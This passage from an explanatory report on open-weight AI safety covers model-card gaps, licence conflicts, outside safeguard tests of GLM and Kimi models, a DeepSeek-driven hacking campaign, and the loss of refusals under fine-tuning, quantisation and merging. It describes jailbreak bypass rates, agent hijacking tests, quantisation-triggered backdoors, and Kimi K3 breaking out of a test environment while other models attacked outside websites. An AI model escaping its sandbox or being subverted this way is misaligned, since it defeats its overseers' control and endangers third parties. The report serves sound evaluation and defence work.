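These counts do not measure the quality of a card, because a keyword can appear in a single warning that the model "may generate harmful content" as well as in a detailed test report. Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections consist of such general warnings. These sections often leave out how the developer tested the model, which failures it found and what kinds of attack made the safeguards fail. A company could not learn from them whether the safeguards fail after ten messages of persuasion or when a user disguises a request as role play.

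A keyword count can also underrate a developer that publishes its tests outside the model card. OpenAI published its tampering tests of gpt-oss in a separate paper, so a search of the model card could miss much of the most thorough reporting that Casper and colleagues found.

Chae and colleagues found no sign that popular models have better safety documentation, even though more people depend on them. Download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related keywords model cards contained. Cards for widely used models from DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI ranged from sparse to extensive.

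The number of safety keywords in a model card depended more on the developer than on the model's popularity. Cards for Meta and Google models tended to have many, while cards for Qwen models had few. When Chae and colleagues compared the wording of the cards, those from the same developer often formed clusters, which suggests that the cards reflect company habits more than users' needs. A high download count is therefore not evidence that a model's safety documentation is good. But all 500 models were popular, so the study does not show whether cards for obscure models contain even less safety information.

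The sample also gives heavy weight to developers that publish many versions. Qwen accounts for 96 of the 500 models, so Alibaba's way of writing cards has a large effect on the totals. Casper and colleagues, by contrast, counted Qwen3 once. Chae and colleagues' percentages describe the cards users are likely to come across on Hugging Face, but are less useful for estimating how many companies document their models well.

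Model cards also often omit where a model's behaviour came from. Many developers train new models partly on the output of older ones, using either the older models' answers as examples to imitate or their ratings of the new model's responses. The new model can pick up an older model's refusal patterns or weaknesses without downstream developers knowing. Thinking Machines Lab disclosed that it used Kimi K2.5 in training Inkling, but developers have no standard way to report this.

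Tse and colleagues explain that many products can be built on a few base models, so one flaw may make them all fail in similar ways. A company that does not know which models influenced its own may not realise that a warning about such a flaw applies to it.

### Why a permissive licence can undercut a use policy

A developer's use policy can conflict with its licence, which sets out what users may legally do. Many open-weight developers use licences written for ordinary software. In Chae and colleagues' sample, 61.4% of the models had a permissive licence, most commonly Apache 2.0 (223 models) or MIT (63 models), both of which allow almost any use.

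For 89 of the 106 models with a use policy, including Meta's Llama models, the restrictions are part of a custom licence. The other 17 are Google's Gemma models, which have a separate list of prohibited uses.

Alibaba also has a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues did not count it because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Counting all 96 Qwen models would have raised the share of models with a policy from 21.2% to 40.4%. The lower figure is therefore better read as the share of models with a policy that users are likely to find, rather than the share whose developer has written one.

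The model card gives the Qwen model's licence as Apache 2.0, which does not limit what people may use the model for. A company could therefore use the model for something that Alibaba's policy forbids without breaking the licence. The licence's conditions apply mainly to redistribution. For example, anyone who passes the model on must include a copy of the licence and mark any files they changed.

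If Alibaba objected, the company could reply that the licence gave it permission. Alibaba would then have to show that the company had separately agreed to the usage policy, or at least had proper notice of it. American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website links to without asking anyone to accept them. In 2014 a federal appeals court refused to hold a Barnes & Noble customer to such terms. Alibaba's position could be weaker still, because the model card does not refer to the policy.

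The policy can also easily get lost when others redistribute the model. The company could adapt Qwen and pass the new version on under Apache 2.0, and its customers might never learn that Alibaba had prohibited any uses. The same tension can arise with gpt-oss, which OpenAI also released under Apache 2.0 with a usage policy, although a court would have to consider the exact wording and how OpenAI presented the policy.

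Developers can avoid this conflict by writing the restrictions into the licence. But the model then no longer counts as open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition, which does not allow a licence to exclude particular fields of use. A custom licence also means more work for users, whose lawyers already know Apache 2.0 but must read the new licence in full. The terms can become complicated when one model builds on another. DeepSeek's distilled models, smaller models trained to imitate a larger one, carry both the MIT licence and the terms of the models DeepSeek built them from.

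Even a carefully written custom licence may be hard to enforce. Open-source licences rest on copyright, which protects works of human authorship, and courts have not settled whether model weights qualify. The developer also has to discover a violation before it can act.

A criminal who plans to write ransomware has little reason to follow a use policy, so these policies are likely to have most effect on companies that want to follow the rules and on hosting companies, which can apply them to their own customers. Both kinds of companies need to be able to find and understand the policy.

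Stricter terms can also make independent safety work harder. Casper and colleagues note that some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise to refrain from legal action against researchers who test their models in good faith. Some also impose terms or technical obstacles that hinder this testing. For example, a ban on producing harmful content could apply to a researcher testing how easily a model produces it. A developer could explicitly exempt safety research in its policy.

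Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that records which models influenced a new one, how its developer trained it to behave and how it performed in specific tests. They also want standard use policies, included in licences written for open weights. They make these proposals in a position paper, but its findings on missing policies do not depend on whether the proposals would work.

### How open-weight developers compare with closed ones

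All three surveys covered only open-weight models, so they cannot show whether closed models have better documentation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compares both kinds of developer in its AI Safety Index. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies and recorded what each had disclosed about testing one of its models for dangerous abilities.

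The institute found a statement from Meta that it had tested whether Llama 4 could help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, but Meta did not disclose the scope or method of the tests. Meta gave more detail on cybersecurity, describing the kinds of attack it had considered and outlining its approach. The institute found nothing about tests of the model's ability to do AI research or its tendency to deceive its users or developers.

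The institute marked DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max "Not Mentioned" in all four areas. For Z.ai, it added only that the company had run its final safety evaluations on the version it released. Anthropic devoted 12 pages of its document on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to biological risks and compared the model's performance with humans'. OpenAI spent five pages on biological and chemical risks for GPT-5, and Google spent three for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

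These entries show large differences between companies, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of publishing weights. Qwen3-Max is a closed model, so Alibaba's silence about it has nothing to do with open release. OpenAI and Google both publish open-weight models, but the index assessed them on closed ones and so did not cover the tampering tests of gpt-oss. xAI disclosed no tests of how well Grok-4, also a closed model, could do AI research. The models also differ in age, since R1 came out eight months before Claude Sonnet 4.5.

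In the same edition of the index, a panel of independent experts gave each company an overall grade, and none reached a B. According to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*, Anthropic did best, narrowly ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while the three Chinese companies all received grades in the D range, with Alibaba the lowest at D-minus. DeepSeek and Alibaba failed the assessment's section on safety frameworks, the documents in which a company explains how it identifies and handles serious risks. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had not published one.

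A company's overall grade reflects not only what it reports about its models but also governance, present-day harms and plans for controlling AI that is more capable than humans. Every company did badly on those plans. The reviewers credited Chinese companies with a stronger baseline of accountability than Western companies on some indicators, because China has binding rules on labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents.

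The finding on safety frameworks is out of date for two of the three Chinese companies. Z.ai published a joint framework with Concordia AI in November 2026, and DeepSeek adopted its own policy in December. Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight developers should set more cautious capability thresholds for further precautions than closed developers do, because they cannot add most controls after release. They also note that nobody had yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

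A framework describes how a developer should assess a model, but users also need the results for the version they download. Tencent has promised to release technical safety documents with the weights of Hy4. If these documents list the tests, the model version and the failures, users will learn more from them than from most of the model cards that Chae and colleagues examined.

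## What do outside tests and misuse reports show about the released models?

Developers publish so little that the best evidence on how open-weight models respond to harmful requests comes from government institutes, non-profits, security companies and competitors. Their tests found that leading models often refuse requests that state a criminal purpose but do similar work when no such purpose is mentioned. Investigators have also found hackers using DeepSeek's models in real attacks, although it is often unclear whether they ran the weights themselves or used an online service.

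### How GLM-5.2 behaved on CAISI's own servers

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) is one of the most detailed public tests of an open-weight model's safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that evaluates AI models. It finished the assessment on 8 July 2026 and published it on 17 July, a month after Z.ai released the model's weights on 16 June.

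Z.ai had reported no results on cyber ability, agent security or safeguards. It had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI checked this claim with its own private test, which no developer could have trained on, and GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It chose a version stored at 8 bits per parameter because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own customers. Before running the tests below, it reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that neither the compression nor a set-up mistake had distorted the model. A jailbreak is wording designed to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Agent hijacking means planting instructions in material that an AI agent reads, so that the agent works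 for the attacker instead of its user.

| Test | What CAISI did | How GLM-5.2 behaved |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber requests | Sent 30 requests with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, first as written and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most of them both times |
| Exploit development | Set 10 tasks in which the model had to turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack, over up to 300 messages | Never refused |
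| Biology | Asked sensitive questions, with and without public jailbreaks | Answered more often and in more detail than US models, but less often than other Chinese models |
| Hijacking with public attacks | Planted instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, using the best of 31 known attacks | Never fell for them |
| Hijacking with tailored attacks | Had an automated system search for attacks suited to each model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed US models |

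GLM-5.2 seems to have responded more to the stated purpose of a request than to the work it involved. CAISI stated a malicious purpose in each of the 30 cyber requests because much security work is dual-use, and a criminal may need the same exploit as a company testing its own network. The ten exploit tasks stated no such purpose, and the model worked on all of them. It would therefore probably refuse to write ransomware for an attack on a hospital, but it might well help someone find and exploit the weakness that lets the ransomware in. This behaviour suits honest security testers but offers little protection against an attacker who does not say what the exploit is for.

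The public jailbreaks were of little use to an attacker. In both cyber and biology, they often made the model's answers less detailed. CAISI measured detail as well as compliance because a model can appear to comply with a jailbreak and still produce nothing useful.

A model that complies with harmful requests is dangerous only if it is also capable, and GLM-5.2 was well behind the best closed models at writing exploits. ExploitBench, the public benchmark from which CAISI took its ten tasks, covers 41 vulnerabilities and awards points for each stage of an exploit. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the points, against 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI had the American models' filters switched off for this comparison, so their scores are higher than an ordinary customer could expect. The security company Irregular also ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Irregular's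 *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model showed strong technical ability in reverse engineering, memory corruption and custom exploit development, and did best on self-contained tasks.

The biology result is harder to interpret because CAISI scored whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. A detailed wrong answer would count against GLM-5.2 as much as a correct one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper on testing open-weight models for misuse, explains that automated tests are easy to repeat and can be broad, but do not capture well how a person would interact with a model over days or weeks. Uplift trials come closer to this because they compare the performance of a group given access to the model with that of a group without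 it. CAISI did not run an uplift trial on GLM-5.2.

In the safeguard tests, CAISI left the American models' public filters in place but added none to GLM-5.2 or the other open-weight models. The comparison fairly reflects what users of each model would encounter. However, it cannot separate the effect of filters from the effect of training, so it does not prove that Z.ai trained its model less carefully than OpenAI or Anthropic did. A company that added a good biology filter to GLM-5.2 might close much of the gap for its own customers.

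Resistance to hijacking is the most encouraging result, and it is important to a company that wants an agent to read its email. Someone who downloads a model to commit a crime has a reason to remove its refusals but not this resistance, since nobody wants their own agent to obey strangers. The evidence is still thin. The tailored attacks covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, and CAISI calls GLM-5.2 only "potentially" more robust than other Chinese open-weight models.

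CAISI did not alter the weights in its tests. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because a person who has the weights can also remove the refusals.

### Why a second test found no refusals at all

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, tested GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's API. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark.

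The two tests conflict less than they seem to. In cyber, SaferAI's result is close to what CAISI saw in the exploit tasks, where GLM-5.2 also refused nothing. CAISI recorded refusals mainly when it stated a malicious purpose outright, which isn't necessary in a benchmark of technical skill. In biology, the two organisations asked different questions. Refusal rates depend on the requests used, so GLM-5.2 can refuse most cyber requests in one test and none in another.

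Claude's refusals would stop many attackers, but they would also stop a defender who needs the same analysis. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 when guardrails on American models hindered its investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents.

SaferAI and CAISI also accessed the model in different ways. A test through an API also tests the host's changes, which may include a system prompt, a filter, further compression of the model, or settings that differ from the previous week's. If the service declines a request, the tester often cannot tell whether the model refused it or a filter blocked it, and someone who downloads the weights does not get the filter. A good result from an API can therefore make the downloadable model look safer than it is.

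SaferAI's tasks went through on Z.ai's own servers, where Z.ai could have blocked them. Neither the model's training nor any filter Z.ai was running stopped them, and the weights alone would probably do no better. A different host could still have blocked the same tasks with its own filter.

CAISI did not query Z.ai's API or any other company's, and warns that tests of those services may give different results, especially on security and safeguards. A company that plans to buy GLM-5.2 from a cloud host could learn from CAISI's report how the model behaves without protection, but it would still have to test the host's service.

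*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared two set-ups of Moonshot's Kimi K3, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of Moonshot's filter. In one, Moonshot hosted the model with its filter and step-by-step reasoning on. In the other, a different company hosted the official weights with no filter and with reasoning off. Any difference between the results could come from the host, the filter or the reasoning setting. A cleaner experiment would change only the filter.

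### Kimi K3

AISI, the British institute that measured how far open-weight models lag in cyber ability, tested Kimi K3 together with CAISI. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights were due, and updated it in August. Moonshot still released the weights, and Agarwal's audit of 10 August used the official version.

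Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations, and its attempts were more successful than GLM-5.2's. On AISI's simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

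On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, slightly more than in CAISI's earlier test. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached it for about 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. AISI and CAISI call the assessment preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a small selection of tests. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench.

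Kimi K3 also broke out of one of AISI's testing environments, according to Ding and Anderson. Unlike models from OpenAI and Anthropic during the summer, it did not go on to attack other companies' websites. Researchers said at the time that the episode showed the model lacked cybersecurity controls. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were closed, so this kind of failure is not limited to open-weight models.

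DeepSeek V4-Pro was only slightly more resistant in AISI's earlier tests. It occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but complied when AISI tried the same task a few more times. AISI describes its evaluations of recent open-weight models as "largely unimpeded by safeguards".

### GLM-5.3, tested by a competitor

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own tests in the post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

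GLM-5.3 was much better at exploiting software than GLM-5.2. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. On 100 harder tasks from a private Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4%, while GLM-5.2 succeeded on none. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview because of abilities like these.

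Anthropic also had human researchers work with the models. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files from a visitor's computer. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, which took 20 minutes of human attention and cost $20.40. All of this took place in isolated environments, so it shows what the models can do but is not evidence of criminal use.

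The findings on safeguards depend heavily on the test. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that the unmodified GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, so a customer who tried a few dozen blunt requests would have seen nothing wrong with it. But when Anthropic tried simple ways around the refusals, they worked between 64% and 100% of the time. None of them worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. After Anthropic altered the weights to remove refusals, GLM-5.3 refused 6% of harmful requests and GLM-5.3-Flash refused 14%.

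Anthropic competes with Z.ai. It sells closed models, campaigns for regulation, and was considering a stock market listing when it published the post. It also chose the tests and decided how to present them. Fasano and colleagues write that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards", which is a harsh description of a model that refuses plain requests about as often as Claude. The claim about cyber ability is better supported, because CAISI independently reached a similar view. The bypass rates come from Anthropic alone. They fit CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2's refusals also depended on how a request was framed, but they would be more convincing if a tester with no commercial interest in the result repeated the tests.

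Z.ai describes its safeguards differently. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that it said it had added systems to GLM-5.3 that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai acknowledged before the release that it could not control how people modify or use the model afterwards. Z.ai's own customers may therefore get much stronger safeguards than people who download the weights.

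Tom's Hardware points out that running the full GLM-5.3 still takes a great deal of computing power, more than most people have at home. That requirement is a much smaller obstacle for a state-backed group or a criminal gang that can rent or steal server capacity, and GLM-5.3-Flash needs less computing power.

### Closed models also fail tests

Far.ai, a non-profit that studies AI safety, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each. On this evidence, customers cannot assume that a model resists misuse just because its weights are private.

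According to The Next Web, xAI and Google can patch their models once they learn of a jailbreak, and every user then gets the patched version. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading systems before and after they launch, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes how companies use the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards.

The advantage depends on closed developers making the repairs, and a single test cannot show whether they do. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, runs a platform intended to follow models over time. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, it covers 15 leading developers of open and closed models and tracks the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of human control. Repeated tests on the same scale could show whether a developer's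 new models are safer than its old ones, which one-off assessments by different organisations cannot do reliably.

### DeepSeek in a hacking campaign

On 29 October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike reported the clearest public case of attackers using an open-weight model family on a large scale. It said a hacking group linked to China, which it calls Vapor Panda, had targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, including foreign ministries, telecommunications providers, and American defence and semiconductor companies.

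The group used ARTEX, a program that gives a language model the tools to carry out an intrusion. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes how a main agent assigned work to planning and worker agents, which recorded their findings in a shared store and tried another approach when one failed. ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A human operator gave instructions in Chinese at important points. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone processed about 1.4 billion tokens, or word fragments.

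The number of attacks counted as successful depends on the standard of proof. CrowdStrike's report confirms that the attackers were active inside nine organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets had been compromised. That figure includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attackers had got in.

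AI mainly made the attackers faster. A CrowdStrike executive said that a person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The techniques were familiar. Against one Greek government body, the operator supplied authentication keys from a 2022 file, which the organisation had probably not changed since, and the agent used them to read mailboxes. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* reports that CrowdStrike thinks the software probably lets one operator pursue more targets at once than they could by hand. CrowdStrike's advice to replace old keys and patch exposed equipment would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

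It is unclear from accounts of the campaign whether Vapor Panda ran a DeepSeek model on its own machines, rented it from a hosting company or used DeepSeek's API, so it is also unclear how much the open weights contributed. If the group used the API, its traffic passed through DeepSeek's servers, and the company could have noticed the misuse and closed the account, as the provider of a closed model could. In that case, the problem was DeepSeek's monitoring or the model's failure to refuse, and publishing the weights made no difference. If the group ran the model itself, no provider could have noticed the misuse.

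ARTEX also doesn't depend on open-weight models. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the tool's documentation. Google's threat researchers have so far seen no evidence of hacking without any human involvement. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies, including a commercial edition, are still circulating.

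### What other misuse reports add

TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research firm, found that groups affiliated with the Chinese government used DeepSeek at several stages of their attacks. The firm obtained scripts and logs that document this, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. One group used DeepSeek to write exploit code, and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek.

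TeamT5 says that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI. The groups may also have gained staff or new orders over the same period, so AI may not account for the whole increase. The researchers also could not always identify which model the groups used.

TeamT5 says hackers choose DeepSeek for its performance, low running costs, ease of customisation and relatively lax safeguards. Hackers also want Western models, it says, but have to work much harder to get past their guardrails. TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, a more powerful model that it believes is too expensive for hackers to run. A cheaper model with weak safeguards may therefore do more harm than the most capable open-weight model, and tests that concentrate on the newest flagship could miss that harm.

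Criminals have also shown interest in GLM-5.2. Nine days after the model's release, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported on discussions of it in hacker forums. A capable free model could spare criminals the expense of purpose-built malicious models. These discussions are much weaker evidence than the logs TeamT5 obtained, because they do not show that anyone carried out an attack.

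Attackers misuse closed models too. The security firm TeamT5 found that a group called Slime22 had used Anthropic's Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems. Another firm, CyCraft, found that a company selling hacking tools had consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. CyCraft learned this from thousands of screenshots left on a public shared drive.

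Anthropic has documented much more misuse of its own models. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.

Incident counts are a poor way to compare open-weight and closed models. Anthropic can search its own records for misuse, so a closed model may have a long list of known incidents partly because its developer looks for them. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own machines, investigators usually have to wait for the attacker to make a mistake or for a victim to find traces of the intrusion. Even then, they may not be able to identify the model, as with Vapor Panda's second model.

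## Which safeguards last once the weights have been downloaded?

Filters, usage monitoring and account bans disappear on download unless the new operator sets up its own. Refusals come with the weights, but later changes to the model can weaken them, even unintentionally. The hardest safeguard to undo is keeping the model from learning harmful knowledge in the first place, because someone then has to find suitable data and train the model on it.

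The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists three uses for filters that developers publish alongside their weights, even though users can switch the filters off. They can prevent accidental harm, stop misuse by unsophisticated users, and give downstream developers something to build into their products. For example, a hospital that offers patients a chatbot has no reason to switch the filter off.

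People with modest resources can deliberately remove the refusals from open weights, and OpenAI found that this doesn't have to reduce a model's general ability. Refusals therefore work mainly with users who don't try to remove them, including companies that adapt a model for honest purposes, though those companies can still remove them by accident.

### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

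In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, with no harmful examples, could make a model comply with more harmful requests. Later work found the same effect in many open-weight model families. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that the damage sometimes peaks after as few as 100 harmless training examples.

In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in four small models. They fine-tuned each model for one pass on up to five kinds of harmless data and compared refusal rates before and after. The rates in the table are averages over seven tests in which refusing is the right response.

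| Model | Before | After maths | After code | After general instructions | After medicine | After law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 77.5% | 51.1% | 40.4% | 56.5% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | 72.5% | 13.6% | 33.9% | 62.4% | 42.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 47.2% | 43.7% | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | 60.9% | 65.2% | 34.4% | – | – |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases. Training on general instructions greatly reduced refusals in all four models, but the effect of training on code ranged from almost nothing in Qwen3-4B to a near-total loss of refusals in Llama-3.2-3B. A company therefore can't tell from the subject of its training data how much safety its model will lose. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

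The average also hides differences between the tests. After medical fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench. A company that used only HarmBench could have concluded that its model was still fairly safe.

The mild effect of fine-tuning on maths may not hold generally. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, caused substantial safety losses in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. When Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, it lost only 2.8 points. Different training settings or safety tests could explain the gap.

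Researchers have several explanations for why harmless data does this. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes work suggesting that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and depends on a small share of the weights. A model that begins "I'm sorry" will usually go on to refuse. Ordinary fine-tuning data contains thousands of examples that start helping immediately and often none that refuse, so training on it can change those first words for harmful requests too. Another explanation is that safety training is much shorter than the training before it, so a model easily returns to its earlier behavior. Unusual examples in the data and overly aggressive training settings may add to the problem. These explanations are not settled, and Seth and colleagues cite one study that could not cleanly separate the changes that affect safety from those that affect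 ability.

Two of the case studies resemble what a company might do. In the first, training Llama-3.2-3B as a clinical assistant on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors lowered its refusal rate on HarmBench from 87.0% to 57.5%. Its score on a medical exam held steady, so a team that checked only medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals.

The other model was fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only slightly, from 91.5% to 87.5%. On adversarial prompts about fair lending, its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that justified a decision by a trait such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The original model already did badly on these prompts, and fine-tuning made it worse in a way that a general safety test would barely have detected.

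Fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built from. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their originals, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. The study concludes that medical fine-tuning can preserve safety, but only if developers design for it.

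A company can also repair some of the damage. Seth and colleagues raised the refusal rate of the Llama-3.2-3B coding model from 13.6% to 68.0% with a correction to the weights that takes seconds, and to 99.1% with further training. However, a model with a very high refusal rate may also refuse harmless requests, and one repair method reduced a model's maths score to zero. Repairs can also be uneven. After repair, the loan model refused 97.5% of general harmful requests, more than before fine-tuning, but 83.3% of its fair-lending answers still contained biased justifications.

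### What quantisation does to refusals

Many people run compressed copies of models made by someone other than the original developer. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that compression can weaken safeguards, but measurements have found both weaker and stronger safeguards after compression.

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared three small models with their 4-bit copies. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts, and the 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, by contrast, gave harmful answers more often than the original in a separate test of how easily refusals give way. An automated judge found harmful content in 24.2% of the copy's answers and 18.0% of the original's, and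 human labels pointed to a larger increase. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

Quantisation rounds each weight, which introduces a small error, and the pattern of these errors affected refusals more than their size did. When Kaya shuffled the errors among the weights without changing their size, the average effect on refusals nearly disappeared. The number of bits does not explain the results, since another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, did not change refusals in Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen2.5-3B. Kaya also cites an audit by Kadadekar in which some compressed versions changed refusal rates by up to 57 points, but no Q4_K_M version changed them by more than 3.

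Overall rates stayed about the same with 8-bit copies, although 3% to 10% of verdicts on individual prompts changed. This mildly supports CAISI's decision to test GLM-5.2 at 8 bits, but Kaya's models have 3 to 4 billion parameters, far fewer than GLM-5.2.

A host can also compress the KV cache, the memory a model uses to keep track of the current conversation. This doesn't change the weights, so it can affect refusals even if the host serves the official version. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured refusals of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench.

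| Model | Refusals without compression | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8% | 91.9% | 47.7% | 14.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 94.4% | 96.3% | 40.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 17.7% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72.7% | 72.7% | 77.5% | 6.5% |

Refusal rates hardly changed when models were compressed to 4 bits but collapsed at 2 bits. Compression to 2 bits may also damage the answers, so a fall in refusals does not necessarily mean an equal rise in useful help for criminals. The stable rates at 4 bits can hide lost refusals. Mistral-7B's rate fell by only about one point, but the model complied with 15.2% of the prompts it had previously refused, and new refusals on other prompts offset most of these losses.

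Kaya cites research showing that an attacker can also prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once someone quantises it. A company that tests only the original and then deploys a 4-bit copy would miss both this tampering and any accidental change caused by quantisation.

### What merging does to refusals

Merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models into one without further training. Someone might merge a model that is good at law with one that is good at French to try to get both skills. Safety does not reliably carry over to the merged model. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) cites 2024 work by Hammoud and colleagues, which found that one misaligned model can compromise the model produced by merging it with safe ones.

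Partial failures can be hard to spot. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes merged models that begin with a refusal but then offer general strategies or parts of a procedure. A test that checks only for an opening refusal would count such an answer as safe.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged the chat versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their own base models, which had not yet been through instruction training. Scores on a test of toxic text got worse as the share of the base model grew, and settled near the base models' level of about 43% to 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, with Qwen staying between 60% and 62%. The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk to the world, because anyone can already download the base model. But a company that replaces its chat model with the merged one still gives its customers a less safe model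 than they had before.

Merging can also preserve refusals while weakening other skills. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, models kept the ability to refuse after every merge but largely lost the ability to classify requests. Refusal training had changed the weights in each layer four to five times as much as classification training had, so its effect dominated when the weights were merged. A merged model with a high refusal rate may therefore be refusing because it has become bad at telling requests apart.

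### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

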